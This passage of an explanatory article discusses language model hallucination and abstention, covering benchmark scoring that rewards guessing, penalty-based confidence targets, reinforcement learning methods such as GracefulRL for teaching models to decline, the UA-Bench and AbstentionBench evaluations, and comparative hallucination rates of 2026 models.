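Here s is the share of training examples whose question appears only once, E is the number of possible wrong answers, N is the number of examples, and δ measures how badly calibrated the model is. For birthdays, E is 364. If s is 20% and N is 100 million, a perfectly calibrated model will almost certainly be wrong at least 18% of the time.

Hallucination is still avoidable. A program that answers from a database and otherwise says "I don't know" never hallucinates, but it also does not imitate text well. Later training could teach a model to abstain, but Kalai and colleagues argue that popular tests discourage this. Nine of the ten they reviewed gave no credit for "I don't know", and the tenth gave partial credit at best. On a test that gives no credit for abstaining, a guess with a 5% chance of being right still earns 0.05 points on average.

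They propose stating a confidence target t in the instructions. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points. With a target of 0.75, the penalty is 0.75/0.25 = 3 points. (The paper misprints it as 2.) A model with probability p of being right then expects

p − 3(1 − p) = 4p − 3

points from answering, which is positive only if p is above 0.75. This is Chow's rule with an abstention cost of 0.25. The table gives the average score for answering under different targets.

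| Chance of being right | No penalty | Target 0.5 (penalty 1) | Target 0.75 (penalty 3) | Target 0.9 (penalty 9) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.30 | −0.40 | −1.80 | −6.00 |
| 60% | 0.60 | 0.20 | −0.60 | −3.00 |
| 80% | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.20 | −1.00 |
| 95% | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.50 |

Some school examinations already deduct marks for wrong answers but not for blank ones. Kalai and colleagues want the main tests that developers compete on, such as the programming test SWE-bench, to score models the same way, because a few special tests for hallucination can't outweigh the many that reward guessing.

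As with Chow's rule, the result depends on how well the model can estimate its chance of being right, and later training can damage this ability. GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after pretraining, but less so after reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good responses.

### Training a model to decline

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts each problem many times, and training makes the attempts with above-average rewards more likely. The obvious way to teach abstention is to give a reward of 1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one, and a value c between the two for abstaining. To maximize its expected reward, the model should answer only if its chance of being right is above c.

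Arora, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully*, found that this often fails. They trained a small network to cross a maze to a goal or go to an easily reached safe square instead. With c = 0.1, the network trained with one standard method stopped using the safe square. With c = 0.3 or more, the network soon went to the safe square every time. A network that rarely succeeds at first earns more from the safe square than from trying for the goal, and once it always goes there, it has no successes to learn from.

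Their method, GracefulRL, maximises a different quantity:

(1 − c) · log P(right) + c · log(1 − P(wrong))

The first logarithm falls without limit as the chance of a right answer approaches zero, so the model can't give up on a problem without a large penalty. For each problem, training works as follows:

1. The model makes N attempts, and a program counts the right answers (R) and abstentions (A).
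2. Each right answer gets a weight of (1 − c)/(R + ε) + c/(R + A + ε). Each abstention gets c/(R + A + ε), and each wrong answer gets 0. The small constant ε stops rare results from having too much influence.
3. The program subtracts the average weight. Training makes attempts with a positive result more likely and the others less likely.

Suppose a model makes 32 attempts at a problem, with c = 0.4 and ε = 1.

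| Result | Attempts | Push per attempt, simple reward | Push per attempt, GracefulRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 1 | +0.68 | +0.295 |
| Abstained | 23 | +0.08 | −0.005 |
| Wrong | 8 | −0.32 | −0.021 |

With the simple reward, the 23 abstentions together receive a push of about 1.9, far more than the single right answer does, so the model learns mainly to abstain. GracefulRL slightly discourages abstaining here because the model can sometimes solve the problem. If none of the 32 attempts had been right, GracefulRL would have encouraged abstaining, so nobody has to label which problems are too hard.

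Arora and colleagues trained a model with 4 billion parameters on mathematics problems, each paired with one of five instructions ranging from always attempting an answer (c = 0) to avoiding guesses (c = 0.8). On AIME, a difficult US mathematics competition, the most cautious instruction cut wrong answers from 79.1% to 8.9%, while right answers fell by only 3.1 percentage points.

The model got at most 21% of the problems right when told to attempt everything, so with the cautious instruction it abstained on at least 73% of them. Most of these abstentions were sensible, since it would usually have been wrong, but a user would get few answers. At most two-thirds of the answers it gave were right, although with c = 0.8 the simple reward would favour answering only when the chance of being right is above 80%.

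The new formula may explain some of this remaining guessing, because the incentive that stops a model from giving up also makes it guess on problems it can rarely solve. If a model would be right on 10% of its attempts at a problem, the simple reward at c = 0.8 is highest when the model always abstains. The reward under GracefulRL's formula is highest when it answers 22% of the time, or (1 − 0.8)/(1 − 0.1).

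GracefulRL can also train networks to always choose the safe option. In the maze with c = 0.8, this happened to networks that made 16 or 32 attempts per update, while those that made 64 still succeeded sometimes. When the reward for caution is large, networks apparently need more attempts to find the rare successes.

In Minesweeper, rewarding a model for stopping safely also raised its win rate. Without this reward, the model won 67.4% of games and hit a mine or made an invalid move in 17.0%. With a reward of c = 0.5, it won 77.4% and made one of these errors in 6.0%. Arora and colleagues suggest that careful play leads to positions that are easier to win from.

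A model can also learn to decline more helpfully. *Abstain-R1* (2026) trains a small model to abstain and then explain what is wrong with the question.

### Unanswerable or too hard

Arora and colleagues also tested their mathematics model on part of AbstentionBench. The model's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, rose from 0.47 with a fairly optimistic instruction to 0.68 with the most cautious one. A standard model of the same size scored 0.59. This suggests that abstention learned on mathematics partly carries over to other subjects. The comparison is inexact because they identified their own model's abstentions by a fixed phrase but used a judge to identify the standard model's.

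AbstentionBench labels every question either answerable or unanswerable. If a small model says "I don't know" to a graduate-level physics question that has an answer, the benchmark counts this as a mistake, though the model may have been right to decline. The "stale" scenario has the opposite problem, since someone with today's newspaper may be able to answer a question that the benchmark labels unanswerable.

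In *Beyond "I Don't Know"*, Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026) try to separate flawed questions from questions that are too hard for the model. Their benchmark, UA-Bench, has more than 3,500 questions. For each one, the model must answer, say that the question is flawed, or say that it is too hard. The researchers know in advance which questions are flawed. They count a question as too hard for a particular model if it has an answer but the model fails to give it.

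The distinction matters because a flawed question needs clarification from the user, while a hard one needs a search or a stronger model. In one test question, models had to name the joke that someone removed from Wikipedia's page on dragons on a leap day before 2008. The question has a definite answer, but models that did not know the answer often called the question vague.

The table gives F1 scores for recognising each kind of question.

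| Model | Flawed, knowledge | Too hard, knowledge | Flawed, mathematics | Too hard, mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 74.2% | 67.4% | 82.5% | 86.6% |
| GPT-5 mini | 69.8% | 48.9% | 60.2% | 89.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 72.0% | 29.0% | 57.6% | 70.7% |
| Qwen3-235B, without reasoning | 73.2% | 53.2% | 70.4% | 84.8% |
| Qwen3-235B, with reasoning | 67.9% | 40.5% | 68.1% | 0.0% |

On knowledge questions, these models were better at identifying flawed questions than at saying that a question was beyond their abilities. The reasoning version of Qwen3-235B never correctly said that a mathematics problem was too hard for it. Ren and colleagues suggest that training on solvable problems leads a model to expect a solution, so when it finds none, it responds that the question is flawed.

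These scores do not penalise excessive caution. If a model declines an easy question as too hard, the question counts as too hard for it because it did not answer, and so declining counts as correct. The excessive caution shows up only as lower accuracy, which has to be checked separately.

Ren and colleagues then trained models on a mixture of ordinary mathematics problems, versions with missing information, and much harder versions. The reward was 1 for a right answer or the right reason to decline, 0 for calling a solvable problem too hard, and −1 for anything else. Qwen3-8B's F1 on mathematics rose from 47% to 66% for flawed problems and from 19% to 61% for hard ones, while its accuracy stayed at about 78%.

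They also trained a smaller model only on problems with answers, and its F1 for recognising flawed mathematics problems fell from 69% to 21%. This supports Kalai and colleagues' argument, because the training never gave the model a reason to say that a problem had no answer.

### Models from 2026

Newer models differ widely in how often they guess. Artificial Analysis, a testing firm, defines a model's hallucination rate as the share of the questions it fails to answer correctly on which it gives a wrong answer instead of declining. In June 2026, the rate was 94% for DeepSeek V4 Pro, 86% for GPT-5.5, 48% for Claude Fable 5, 36% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 28% for GLM-5.2, according to arrowtsx.dev's *Bigger models are not the way* (2026).

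By November, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, then unreleased, had a rate of 4.2% on an updated version of the test. Voss reports that this was the lowest among models that answered at least 45% of the questions correctly. The minimum excludes models that get a low rate by declining most questions; a model that always declined would have a rate of zero. If Gemini 4 Carbon and GPT-5.5 each answered 50 out of 100 questions correctly, Gemini would give about 2 wrong answers at these rates and GPT-5.5 about 43. This comparison is rough because the test was updated.

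In *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), OpenAI acknowledged that ChatGPT still hallucinated, though GPT-5 did so significantly less. Its safety report *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (October 2026) also has a section on hallucinations.

In *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers*, Wilcox, Gao and colleagues (2026) tested eight recent models on 194 multiple-choice questions from Arctic research. Each question had four possible answers and an option to abstain. A second version of each question replaced the right answer with another wrong one. The table covers four of the models, and its shares of right and wrong answers are approximations derived from the published scores.

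| Model | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Abstained with the right answer removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Astra | 34% | 3% | 63% | 74% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 45% | 19% | 36% | 47% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 56% | 38% | 6% | 10% |
| ChatGPT 5.6 Sol | 58% | 42% | 0% | 2% |

Wilcox and colleagues count every abstention as false when the right answer is available. But a model that doesn't know the answer should abstain. Astra was right on about 92% of the questions it answered. With a penalty of 3 points for a wrong answer, the four models would score about 25, −12, −58 and −68 points per 100 questions. This reverses their ranking by right answers, so which model looks best depends on the scoring rule.

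Removing the right answer should have made the eight models abstain much more often, but abstention rose by an average of only five percentage points. Even Astra answered 26% of the questions, down from 37%. It probably chose a wrong option on many questions it had previously got right, perhaps because it was picking the most plausible option instead of recalling a fact. No expert checked the questions, which language models wrote from the research papers, so some of the supposedly wrong options may be right.
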